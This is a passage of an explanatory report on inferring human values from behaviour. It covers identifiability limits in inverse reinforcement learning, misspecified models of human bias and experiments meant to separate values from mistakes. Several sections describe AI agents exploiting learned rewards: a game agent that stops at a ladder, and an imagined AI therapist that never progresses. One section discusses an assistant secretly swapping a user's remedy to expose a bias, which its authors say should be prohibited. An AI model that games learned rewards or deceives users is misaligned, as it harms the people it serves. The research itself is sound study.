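These examples also show why inferred values may not transfer safely. When the discount factor or the dynamics change, every set of reward functions that fits the old behaviour contains pairs whose distance apart is the maximum possible or arbitrarily close to it. So whatever the person really wants, some reward function about half the maximum distance away, or further, fits the old behaviour just as well. Watching the person in several environments can narrow the set.

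### Are the worst cases realistic?

The theorems show that a bad reward function can fit the data, but not that a learning system would usually select it. Skalse and Abate considered whether a system's bias toward some reward functions would help. They found that it has no effect on the results about exact equivalence and little effect on those about distance.

Restricting both the rewards people are assumed to have and the rewards the system can infer can help more. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, and not on where the action leads, the slippery-floor example no longer arises. If only one transition in the environment carries a reward, potential shaping is impossible too. But these restrictions help only if people's real values fit them, and a person who cares about arriving safely doesn't value turning the wheel in itself. Even with such a restriction, a system that assumes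 noisy rationality and has the dynamics wrong gets the full ranking right only if its error affects behaviour exactly as a different β would.

Skalse and Abate mostly leave it to later work to determine how likely a bad inference is. An earlier experiment by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), reported in *Human irrationality*, gives some idea of typical errors. They used simulated people because checking an inference about a real person's values would require another way of finding out those values, which could also be wrong. They generated 20 random environments, each with 10 states and two actions. In each environment, three states could carry a reward, and each reward could take one of four values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions.

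Each simulated person departed from perfect rationality in one of eight ways, such as optimism, short-sightedness or random error, at various strengths. A program used up to 30 steps of behaviour to calculate the exact probability of each of the 64 candidates. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true candidate, so lower was better. Treating all 64 as equally likely would score ln 64, or about 4.2.

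When the program wrongly assumed noisy rationality, its inferences could be worse than making no inference. For example, in a second environment, a small grid with holes to fall into, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A noisily rational person would do this only if the larger reward wasn't much larger, so the program concludes that the person has little interest in it.

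Chan and colleagues also found that the program didn't need a perfect model. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength gave much better results than assuming noisy rationality, and so did assuming the wrong one of two forms of short-sightedness.

Biased people often revealed more about their values than rational ones did, provided the program knew their bias. Every type of bias except one based on loss aversion had this effect at some strength. In a driving simulation with four candidate reward functions, a car that planned seven steps ahead merged calmly between two others whatever its driver wanted, so watching it gave a score of 1.383, barely better than the 1.386 from guessing (lower is better). A car that planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its driver cared enough about speed, and the score fell to 0.690, about what ruling out two of the four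 candidates would give.

These results are more encouraging about small errors than the theorems are. Part of the reason must be that the program had only 64 candidates, which limited rewards to a few states and a few values. Such a short list would rarely include two candidates that differed only by potential shaping. By restricting the list, the experimenters had in effect already supplied most of the information about values that the program needed.

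### Being wrong about the options

A system can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied this error, *choice-set misspecification*, in 2020, and Skalse and Abate cite their finding that it can be catastrophic.

For example, suppose Ana knows the true travel times and has a β of 2, but floods close the river road on half of all evenings and the system's model leaves this out. She takes the river road on 98% of the evenings when it is open, or 49% of all evenings. The system infers that she is almost indifferent between it and the ring road, and estimates that the view is worth about ten points to her instead of twelve. If the river road were closed more often, the system would infer that she prefers the ring road. The error comes from assuming that the river road is always open, not from Ana's decisions or the system's formula for them.

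### Mistaking means for ends

People can also mislead a system by thinking ahead. Many methods ask them to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour, and *SP3O* (2026) notes that most work assumes people judge a clip only by the total reward in it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If two clips end before the robot reaches the treasure, both have a total reward of zero. The standard model therefore predicts that people will be indifferent, but they are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot is getting closer.

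According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Knox and colleagues found in 2022 that differences in regret predicted people's preferences better than differences in total reward did. But a model based on regret also relies on a demanding assumption, that people understand the environment well enough to know how much better the agent could have done.

A system that uses the standard model will mistake people's foresight for reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (AAAI 2026) for comparisons of single steps from the same starting point. With unlimited data, the reward the system learns for each state is that state's long-run value, give or take a constant.

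They use a loop of three states to show how much harm this can do. An agent starts in a common state worth 0 points, and each attempt to leave succeeds only one time in a hundred. A successful attempt takes it to an intermediate state worth −1 point. From there it can move to the goal, which is worth 100 points and leads back to the start. Going round the loop earns an average of 0.97 points per step.

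The agent can also stay at the means indefinitely. If the learned reward function gives this state more than about one point, staying scores higher than going round the loop, so the agent never leaves. It then loses a point of true reward at every step, which is the worst possible result. This happens because the learned reward function gives the bonus again at every step. Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching promising states, but it takes the bonus back when the agent leaves, so the agent gains nothing by lingering.

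Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight confusion of this kind has the same effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach. The theorem covers only the three-state example, but they expect the problem wherever an agent can rarely visit the most rewarding states but can easily remain in merely promising ones. Some evidence for this comes from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to use a ladder to get to a key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent on a learned reward function, and the agent stopped at the top of the ladder and stayed there.

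Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that keeps getting patients to resist their compulsions for a minute at a time but never moves on to the longer periods that would cure them. This failure would be harder to spot than the previous one because every session would look like good therapy.

An alternative model by Marklund and Van Roy scores a clip by its total reward plus the long-run value of its last state. Van Roy writes that a system can learn both the rewards and these long-run values from people's choices. This could correct the error, but it still relies on an assumption about how people combine what they see in a clip with what they expect to happen next.

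### Limits on trust

None of this provides a way to find the right planner. To check Skalse and Abate's conditions, a researcher would have to compare the assumed planner with the real one, and anybody who knew the real one could use it instead. But the conditions can show where errors are most dangerous. A researcher who assumes noisy rationality should worry less about the exact value of β than about whether people have false beliefs or care less about the future than the model allows for.

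Skalse and Abate conclude that developers should use IRL cautiously and examine a learned reward function carefully before relying on it. They also suggest combining IRL with other kinds of data and choosing actions with methods that allow for errors in the reward. This advice is reasonable, though examining a reward function only helps if the examiner can recognise a wrong one.

Their analysis also leaves out some of the best-documented human biases. All three standard planners discount the future at a constant rate, whereas people tend to be especially impatient about the near future, and none gives losses more weight than gains. Chan and colleagues simulated both biases, and their results suggest that a system could infer values fairly well if it were given the person's bias. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the experimenters could give it to the program because they had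 chosen it. Real people have a mixture of biases, including some that psychologists haven't discovered.

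## Can human biases be learned from data?

A system might be able to find human biases that psychologists haven't discovered. It would have to estimate how people go wrong from the same behaviour that is supposed to show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate people's mistakes from their values, so every attempt adds an assumption. Some researchers give the system a short list of possible biases. Others let a neural network learn almost any planner and constrain it in some other way.

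### A taste and a temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, chose the short list. Their program allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which makes people especially impatient about the near future. To a hyperbolic discounter, an outcome worth U points after a delay of d steps feels worth

U / (1 + kd)

where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and a step of one day, this person takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow. They would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when the thirtieth day arrives they change their mind and take the $100.

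In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Her route was therefore inefficient if she wanted a doughnut all along, and she never reached the café if that was her goal.

Suppose the nearer doughnut shop is three steps from where she starts, the one on her route is four steps away and the café is six. The café is worth 10 points to her, a doughnut is worth 5.5, and k is 1. At the start, the café feels worth 10/7, or 1.43, and the nearer doughnut 5.5/4, or 1.38, so she heads for the café. When she is one step from the doughnut shop on her route, the café is three steps away and feels worth 2.5, but the doughnut feels worth 2.75, so she goes in.

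An observer who knows k and the value of the café can infer from Alice's choices how much she values a doughnut. If it were worth more than 5.7 points to her, she would have gone to the first shop, and if it were worth less than 5, she would have walked past the second. So she values the café nearly twice as much as the doughnut she ate. The program's inference is harder because it involves weighing many combinations of tastes, impatience, beliefs and random error.

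In a later test, an imaginary diner went to the doughnut shop on two walks and to the café on one. The program put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59%, whereas a model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought the diner preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so this result is compatible with an even split. The test measures whether the program agrees with human judges, who could also be wrong about the diner. Evans and colleagues called for a better standard.

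The program also depends on the normative assumption that the undiscounted values, 10 and 5.5, are what Alice wants, and that her impatience is a distortion. Someone could object that at the shop door she wants a doughnut and gets one. Even under this assumption, any doughnut value between 5 and 5.7 is consistent with the route she walked. Skalse and Abate analyse this remaining ambiguity in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*.

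Other researchers have also modeled limits on thinking. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) describes models that infer both people's goals and how much computation they put into a decision. These models could outperform older models of limited rationality in mazes, a language task and chess.

### Learning the whole planner

Shah and colleagues, who described the student with the missed deadline, trained a neural network to act as the planner so that they wouldn't have to name the biases in advance. The network takes a map of the task and a reward function, and predicts what the person would do.

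The *value iteration network* imitates a standard planning method, which gives each square on a map a value and repeatedly updates it from the values of the surrounding squares. The network replaces the method's fixed rules with adjustable weights, so it can learn to plan badly in the way that a particular person does. It is also *differentiable*, which means that a computer can calculate how a small change to any weight or reward would alter the predicted actions. If the rewards are known, the computer can adjust the weights until the network plans like the person. It can then freeze the weights and, on a new map, adjust the rewards until the predictions match the person's actions.

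The method assumes that people plan in the same way in similar tasks. In an interview, Filan (2020) asked Shah what this meant. Shah said he couldn't define it formally, because a rule that lists a separate response for every map is technically a single planner. In the code, the assumption meant using one network for all the maps and relying on neural networks' tendency to learn simple rules.

That doesn't rule out a reversed planner, which picks the worst action on every map and, given reversed rewards, predicts the same behaviour. Shah and colleagues therefore tried adding one of two further assumptions:

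- **The rewards in some tasks are known.** This rules out the reversed planner directly, because it would walk away from squares that the person is known to want to reach.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The computer first trains the network to imitate perfect planners, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. The reversed planner would still fit, but training starts a long way from it and is unlikely to end there.

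Filan noticed that the strength of the second assumption depends on incidental settings, such as how long training lasts. He suggested instead penalising the network for moving away from the optimal planner, and Shah agreed that this seemed better.

### What the learned planner achieved

Shah and colleagues tested these methods on 12 simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. One agent was perfectly rational. Two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, and only one of them foresaw its own temptations. Another saw only nearby rewards. One was overconfident that its moves would succeed, and one was underconfident. The other six were noisy versions of these.

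Each method learned from 8,000 examples of behaviour. In the version with known rewards, 7,000 of these came with their rewards. Shah and colleagues then had a perfect planner pursue the rewards each method inferred, and measured how much of the maximum true reward it earned. They also tested how well most of the methods predicted an agent's moves after the walls changed.

| Method | Reward earned, average of 12 agents | Reward earned, rational agent | Moves predicted, rational agent |
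|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to plan perfectly | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network trained to be noisily rational | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, neither assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact perfect planner, no network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

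Learning the planner helped on average, though Shah was surprised that knowing some of the rewards added so little to starting near the optimum. With neither assumption, the inferred rewards were about as useful as random ones. Yet this version was the best at predicting the rational agent's moves, so a developer who chose a method by those predictions would have ended up with useless rewards. The exact planner recovered nearly all of that agent's reward but predicted only 25.7% of its moves, compared with 20% for guessing randomly among the five possible moves. High accuracy is hard for any method because several moves are often equally good.

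Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using an approximate planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning people's biases. For the rational agent, replacing the exact planner with a learned one reduced the reward from 98% to about 87%. The exact planner also did better than the learned ones for all five biased agents without noise, even though it ignored their biases. This is partly because a planner could do well on the test without modeling the biases correctly. According to Shah, success mostly depended on finding the most rewarding square, which an agent can reveal even when it takes a poor route there.

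The conclusion is less secure for noisy agents. The exact planner, which assumed perfect rationality, earned only 9% of the reward for the noisily rational agent, compared with 91% for the planner learned from known rewards. This result is why the exact planner's average is so low. A fairer comparison would use an exact planner that allowed for noise, but Shah and colleagues' tables don't include one. Shah told Filan that anyone assuming noisy rationality would do better without the network.

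Filan also objected that many human errors are false beliefs about the world, which these experiments barely covered. Moves had the same effects on every map, so the network could learn one mistaken version of those effects but not how people come to misunderstand a new situation.

By the time of the interview, Shah did not expect the paper to matter for the alignment of very capable AI. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then optimising it perfectly wouldn't work. He still thought a helpful assistant would need to infer what people want, but he expected it to do this mostly by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with them, and only a little by watching them.

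### How would anyone know the reward?

In a simulation, some rewards are known because the programmers wrote them. Filan suggested getting closer to this with real people by paying them in lottery tickets, a method he had seen in economics. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so if expected utility is the right standard, they are worth exactly twice as much as one, however much the person wants the prize. If people behave otherwise, the difference can count as a bias. But the method works only for someone who accepts that a chance of winning should be valued in proportion to its probability, which is a popular normative assumption. Filan added that an experimenter can't hand out tickets indefinitely.

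Games are another source of known rewards, because the experimenter can tell players what to aim for, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their Minecraft blueprints. But what the system learns from a game is hard to apply to the rest of life. Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks. For example, someone who plans a Minecraft house well may still put off writing a paper until the last week.

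Knowing the reward doesn't always reveal the bias either. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated 1,000 drivers who noticed only some of the objects around them. Drivers lost 10 points for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. Each driver weighed the benefit of noticing an object against the mental effort, and also had a tendency to notice or ignore certain kinds of object. A program estimated these tendencies from the rewards and 125 drives by each driver.

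It was much better at detecting a tendency to ignore cones than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Ignoring a parked car is so dangerous that even drivers inclined to do it usually stay attentive, so the tendency rarely shows in their driving. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that more consequential biases can be harder to identify. These are also the biases a helpful system most needs to detect.

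### People who are still learning

Some mistakes fade with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. The observer sees which films the viewer picks but not how much the viewer enjoys them.

Suppose first that the viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero over time. The observer can then simply guess that the viewer's latest choice is their favourite. If each film is worth between 0 and 1 point, someone who acted on these guesses would lose at most one point more in total than the viewer.

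The observer may never learn anything else. A viewer who watches only thrillers may enjoy nothing else or may enjoy every kind of film equally, and has no regret in either case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any inference method, there is a viewer like this about whom its estimates never improve. Similarly, when choices depend on the situation, the observer can count on learning only the favourite action in each situation. That is enough to recommend another thriller, but not to recommend an alternative when no thrillers are left.

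A viewer who keeps making noisy choices reveals more. In the second model, the viewer is noisily rational and gradually learns how much they enjoy each kind of film. The observer counts how often the viewer picks each kind and uses the noisy-rationality formula to convert these frequencies into rewards. If the viewer learns fast enough, observing a hundred times as many choices reduces the observer's average error to roughly a tenth of its size. However, the observer must know β, and the guarantee is weak for kinds of film that the viewer rarely picks.

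Neither model covers a mistake that never goes away, such as Ana's. She usually avoids the river road, so she may never discover how long it takes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that noisy rationality doesn't capture the limits of human thinking, and leave better models of learners to later work.

### Tests with real people

Most of this work uses simulated people, because researchers know their true rewards. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* partly departs from this by replacing the simulated person with a model trained to imitate ten people the researchers had recorded. More accurate planners again led to better inferences, but the researchers could improve the planners only because they already had the right answer.

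In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) learned part of the planner from recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Their system assumes that people have a fixed reward function but look further ahead in some situations than in others. It learns both the reward function and how far ahead they look in each situation.

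On new episodes, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. Plain imitation, which infers no values, did better than both, at 69% and 79%.

The more realistic planner made little difference to the inferred values. Kim and colleagues found correlations of about 0.75 and 0.86 between their rewards and those from the standard method, nearly as high as the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. We can't tell from this agreement whether the standard method had the values roughly right or both methods made the same mistake.

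To check whether their estimates measured foresight, Kim and colleagues also compared them with questionnaires. The estimated foresight of more anxious pedestrians varied less between situations, but the link was weak and was no longer statistically significant after controlling for their scores in the task. When another car was close in front, more impulsive drivers made larger changes to how far they looked ahead. That link was stronger, but the estimates behind it varied considerably between training runs. Such questionnaires are still useful because they provide some evidence about the planner that doesn't come from the behaviour the system is trying to explain.

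### Whose votes count as biased?

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct for bias in the comparisons that train language models. Instead of a fixed β for all raters, they gave each comparison its own:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here D is the probability that bias influenced the rater's choice, as estimated by another language model acting as a judge. The threshold θ determines how high D must be for the choice to lose influence, and k, which does not measure impatience here, determines how sharply that influence drops.

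In the earlier example of two answers about a sleep supplement, three raters choose the one full of confident promises and one rater chooses the careful one. If the judge puts the probability of bias at 0.9 for each of the first three choices and 0.1 for the last, then with k = 10 and θ = 0.5, the first three each get a β of about 0.02 and the last gets about 0.98. The single vote outweighs the other three, and the reward model learns to prefer the careful answer. Because this β depends on which answer the rater chose, and not only on the question, the judge can in effect overrule the majority.

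Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke biases such as anchoring. They generated the votes themselves rather than using real raters, with three votes for the biased answer to every one for the unbiased answer. On the larger of their two sets of questions, a model trained with the method gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. Models trained on the same votes with a fixed β did so less than 2% of the time. With five biased votes for every unbiased one, the new method still reached 53.5%.

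The method's gains depended on how accurately the judge detected each kind of bias. For the 21 kinds that it detected with more than 85% accuracy, the method beat a fixed β by over 80 percentage points. For the four that it detected little better than chance, the advantage was at most one percentage point. For some kinds of bias, the judge initially tended to misidentify which answer was biased. Horter and colleagues corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each kind, reversing the judge's verdicts where necessary. They also chose the values of k and θ that best separated the biased answers from the unbiased ones. The labels served the same purpose as the known rewards in Shah and colleagues' experiment, since they identified the right direction.

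Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario where labelling a few examples of biases would supply most of the normative assumptions a system needs. Horter and colleagues' results give this some support, because 20 examples of each bias were enough to make a fairly weak judge useful. But someone has to write the labels. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* compares labelling clickbait with labelling photos of dogs. People more or less agree on what a dog is, but clickbait is something that people click on and don't ultimately want to see, so anyone who labels it has already judged what people want.

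Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but say they reinterpret people's choices only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is good when logic determines the right answer. For example, many people think a politically active woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

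This defence is weaker for the sunk cost fallacy, which is also on their list. People commit it when they sit through a dull film because they have paid for the ticket. Experiments can show that the ticket price affects whether people stay, but not whether it should. Some may stay because they like to finish what they start, and a system that discounts their choices as biased will never learn this.

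## Can testing people settle what watching them cannot?

An experimenter can create informative situations instead of waiting for them to arise, as an observer must. If the experimenter already knows how someone makes decisions, a few well-chosen situations can be enough to work out what that person wants.

### Several environments and a known planner

For example, Ana's ordinary driving doesn't show whether she turns left towards the river because she values the view or the turn itself, even if she knows the true travel times and is noisily rational. An experimenter can almost settle the question in a single evening by diverting the left-hand route through an industrial estate, because she will keep turning left only if she values the turn itself.

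Cao and colleagues count unknowns to explain why a second environment helps so much. Suppose an environment has three states with two actions in each, so there are six unknown rewards. Noisily rational behaviour reveals one number per state, which is how strongly the person prefers one action to the other. That leaves three numbers undetermined, which correspond to the long-run values of the three states. A second environment, where the same actions lead to different places, supplies three more numbers, which is normally enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. But if the two environments are too similar, small errors in estimating the person's choices become large errors in the rewards.

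Amin and Singh's all-powerful experimenter could create any environment. They also tested a weaker one, who could only add walls to a ten-by-ten grid. The simulated agent valued one square at 10 points, five squares at 1 and the rest at 0. With a single maze, even the best method they tried was off by more than five points, on average, on the square it misjudged most. They propose instead to keep choosing the maze that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does in it. They prove that this takes only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

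### The same test with an unknown planner

Suppose Ana again believes the river road takes 39 minutes. The experimenter adjusts the speed limit on the ring road until Ana takes each road equally often. This happens when the ring road takes 27 minutes, so the river road seems worth −27 to her. An experimenter who assumes she knows the true travel time, 35 minutes, will again value the view at eight points instead of twelve. Slowing down the river road as well doesn't help, because every such test measures only her estimate of the travel time minus the value of the view.

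A better experiment changes her belief. Suppose a display shows that the river road takes 35 minutes, and Ana believes it. She is now indifferent between the roads when the ring road takes 23 minutes, whereas before she was indifferent at 27. This four-minute shift is the size of her mistake. The driver who knows the travel times but dislikes the bends is still indifferent at 27. The display therefore distinguishes the two drivers, which roadworks, fog and new tunnels could not do.

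The experimenter has to assume that the display changes what Ana believes and not what she wants. Without this assumption, the display is as ambiguous as the third button on Armstrong's imaginary agent H, which might have been surgery, a release or a change of taste.

### A bias that looks like a different world

Biechy and colleagues study what an observer can learn about someone whose perception may be distorted. Suppose Ben sleeps badly and takes one of several remedies each night, and each remedy either works or doesn't. He chooses by Thompson sampling, a standard method. For each remedy, he draws one plausible success rate at random from his current beliefs, then takes the remedy with the highest draw, so he occasionally tries remedies he knows little about. In the morning he updates his beliefs without errors of logic, but he may be wrong about whether the remedy worked. An AI assistant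 sees which remedy he takes, but not whether it worked or whether he thinks it did.

Biechy and colleagues define two kinds of distortion:

- **Fixed bias.** Ben perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. His expectations make no difference.
- **Confirmation bias.** Ben always recognises a success, but a disappointing result seems better than it was, by at least a fixed fraction of the gap between the result and what he expected. If he expects a remedy to work with probability m, the chance that he notices a failure is at most C(1 − m)^p, where C is positive and p is greater than 1. As he approaches certainty, this chance shrinks faster than his remaining doubt.

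Confirmation bias can permanently stop Ben from finding the best remedy. Each apparent success makes him more confident, and so less likely to notice a failure or try something else. Biechy and colleagues proved that if he starts out thinking the other remedies are unlikely to be nearly perfect, he has a nonzero chance of taking an inferior remedy every night forever. They also simulated users with four options, the best of which worked 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user got stuck on an option that worked only 50% of the time. The guarantees that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for people who are still learning don't apply here, because those guarantees depend on mistakes fading with experience.

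For fixed bias, Biechy and colleagues prove that watching is useless. If a remedy really works with probability μ, Ben perceives a success with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

With u = 0.75 and v = 0.15, a remedy that works 60% of the time seems to work 51% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 27% of the time. Clara, a hypothetical unbiased user, has remedies that really do work 51% and 27% of the time. She and Ben start with the same beliefs, so Ben is as likely as Clara to take either remedy on the first night. If they take the same one, they are equally likely to perceive a success, and so equally likely to update their beliefs in any given way. The same reasoning applies to every later night, so any sequence of choices is exactly as likely from Ben as from Clara.

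Biechy and colleagues checked this with 10,000 simulated histories of each kind, up to 800 choices long. Standard classifiers and an estimate of the best possible decision rule identified the biased user with an accuracy of 0.500 ± 0.003, the same as tossing a coin. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, did no better.

The bias can even reverse a person's apparent preferences. If u is 0.3 and v is 0.8, a remedy that works 60% of the time seems to work 50% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70% of the time. Ben will come to favour the worse remedy, and an assistant that watches him will see him satisfied with it.

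Outside information could reveal Ben's bias. An assistant that knew from clinical trials how often the remedies work would notice that his habits don't fit the facts. Biechy and colleagues suggest that data from many users in the same environment might also reveal a bias, although a population that all shared it could still look like an unbiased population in a different world.

### Forcing failures

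Without such information, the assistant can experiment. Suppose Ben expects his favourite remedy to work five times in six. The assistant secretly swaps it for tablets that can't work, and makes him take them for sixteen nights. If he has no bias, the failures lower his estimate to about 23%. If confirmation bias makes him see every failure as a success, his estimate rises to about 95%. The assistant then lets him choose freely, and concludes that he is biased if he takes the same remedy again.

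Biechy and colleagues prove that a long enough run of forced failures makes this test as accurate as the experimenter likes, provided the user is confident enough in the option at the start and overlooks enough of its failures. In their main simulation, 16 rounds were enough to reach the target accuracy, although the formula in the proof guarantees it only within 260. A gentler version lets the user choose every time and causes a failure only when they pick the option under test. It needed 27 rounds, but an unbiased user soon gave up on the option and so suffered fewer than ten forced failures on average, compared with 16 in the original test.

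These figures are for an extreme bias. With that simulation's parameters, a user who expects success five times in six notices about one failure in 3,600. When Biechy and colleagues weakened the bias so that this user would notice one failure in nine, the version that forced choices still worked in about 24 rounds, but the gentler version had not reached the target after 600. When Qwen3-4B played a user, it was more likely to report a failure as a success if it had been confident beforehand, as the model of confirmation bias predicts. But it misreported failures at most 35% of the time. If people's confirmation bias is closer to that level, the gentler test may not detect it.

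Some fixed biases stay hidden however many failures the assistant forces. Suppose Ben sometimes overlooks a success but never mistakes a failure for a success, so v = 0. A forced failure then looks the same to him as it does to Clara, his unbiased double, so the assistant can't tell them apart. Forced successes might distinguish them, since Ben would miss some, but the proofs cover only forced failures. If v is above zero, Ben mistakes some forced failures for successes and Clara doesn't, so the assistant can eventually tell them apart, though nobody has shown how quickly. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

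### What a forced failure would show about a real person

The guarantees hold only if the person is one of the types in the model, and the main evidence comes from simulated users who fit that model exactly. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that real choices may also reflect habit, attitudes to risk, strategy or changing goals.

The model assumes that Ben takes a remedy only because he wants it to work, which brings back the original problem of telling values from mistakes. Someone who enjoys a cup of camomile tea at bedtime might keep drinking it after sixteen bad nights, and the test would classify that person as biased.

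Biechy and colleagues don't propose using the test in its current form. They expect that even 16 failures in a row would frustrate people, lose their trust or make them give up on the system. Identifying a bias doesn't correct it or make anyone better off. The test may also wrongly identify someone as biased when their belief is true. They write that "fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited", and would allow experiments only with consent, where little is at stake and people can check the evidence against their beliefs. Researchers would also need control groups to tell a change of belief from tiredness or annoyance.

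### Asking better questions

An experimenter can often avoid deceiving people by asking them what they would do. For example, the experimenter could ask both drivers which road they would take if they knew the river road took 35 minutes. Ana would choose the river road, and the driver who dislikes the bends would choose the ring road. Their answers would tell the two drivers apart, as the display does, provided that both answer honestly and can predict what they would do.

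Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this idea to inattention. Suppose someone teaches a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee and consistently keeps it well away from a laptop, but not from a person. The teacher may not care about the distance to the person, or may have been too busy with the laptop to think about it. The robot starts with a diagnosis of which aspects of the task the teacher covered well, which they neglected and which are irrelevant. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught aspects, assumes the irrelevant ones don't matter, and discards its conclusions about the neglected ones. It then shows the teacher pairs of movements and asks which is better, choosing pairs for which the answer should be most informative. These pairs tend to differ in the neglected aspects, because the robot is most uncertain about those. The robot can also tell the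 teacher what to pay attention to.

In simulations, this method recovered 13% more of the true reward on average after five questions than a standard method of choosing questions, and 30.8% more in the best case. In a study with 12 people, the revised starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the results significantly, and each helped more when combined with the other. However, Merker and colleagues had told the participants what to aim for and given the robot the correct diagnosis. The method also assumes that answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones.

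The explanations also had a drawback. When the teacher had neglected only one aspect, asking simulated people to concentrate on it eventually made the results worse, because their answers no longer showed how to balance it against the others. One participant preferred to balance the aspects without guidance. Similarly, an assistant that told Ana to think only about travel times could learn what she thinks of them but not how much she values the view from the river.

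### Predicting what someone will do next

If experiments are expensive, an observer might hope to predict behaviour in new situations from behaviour in familiar ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far this is possible for an AI system that always maximises a known goal and is right about the effects of its decisions in its training environment. These assumptions are generous, and most of this report is about people who don't satisfy them.

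In their example, an AI doctor chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Some new patients are taking another drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two causal models fit everything observed so far. In one model, A succeeds 80% of the time for the new patients and B 20%. In the other, A succeeds 40% of the time and B 80%. The observer doesn't know which model the AI doctor uses, so can't predict which treatment it will choose.

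Bellot and colleagues derive exact limits on such predictions. Here, the AI doctor may believe that A's success rate is anything from 40 percentage points lower than B's to 80 points higher, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. Observations from more environments narrow the range. The range covers every possibility if the observer knows that the environment has changed but not how, or if they don't know how the system's real goal relates to the one they measured. If the two goals are closely related, the range may still be informative.

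Experiments can reveal an agent's beliefs if its goals are known. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an agent that chooses between two treatments and switches at the point where they seem equally good to it. An observer who knows what the agent wants can work backwards from that point to the effects it expects. Richens and Everitt prove more generally that an agent that keeps performing well when an experimenter interferes with different parts of its environment must reveal an approximately correct causal model of the parts that matter to its goal. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to extract a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals.

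Ana's case works the same way. If the experimenter knew that she valued the view at twelve points, her indifference at 27 minutes would show that she believed the river road took 39. If the experimenter knew her belief instead, the same result would show how much she valued the view. An experimenter who knew neither would learn only how the two are related.

### Which explanations can experiments exclude?

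An experiment can separate two explanations if they predict different behaviour in a situation the experimenter can create. This is true of many ordinary disagreements about what people want. Giving someone accurate information can show whether a choice reflected a false belief or a taste, and asking about a detail they neglected can show whether they overlooked it or did not care. Forcing failures can expose a strong confirmation bias, at least in someone who is known to care only about success. In each case, the experimenter has to assume that the intervention affects only one part of the person's decision.

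No experiment can remove the need for such assumptions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, every reward function fits the person's behavior even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Those situations can include every display, question and forced failure an experimenter might try.

Testing has a more practical limit when the experimenter and the person agree on all the facts. Alice sets out for the vegetarian café but gives in to the doughnut shop on the way. An experimenter could offer her a route that avoids the shop, and might find that she would pay to take it before leaving home but wants a doughnut whenever she reaches the shop door. This would be good evidence that she is tempted and foresees it, but it would not show whether an assistant should serve the preference she has when planning the walk or the one she has at the door.

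## Can looking inside the decision-maker settle it?

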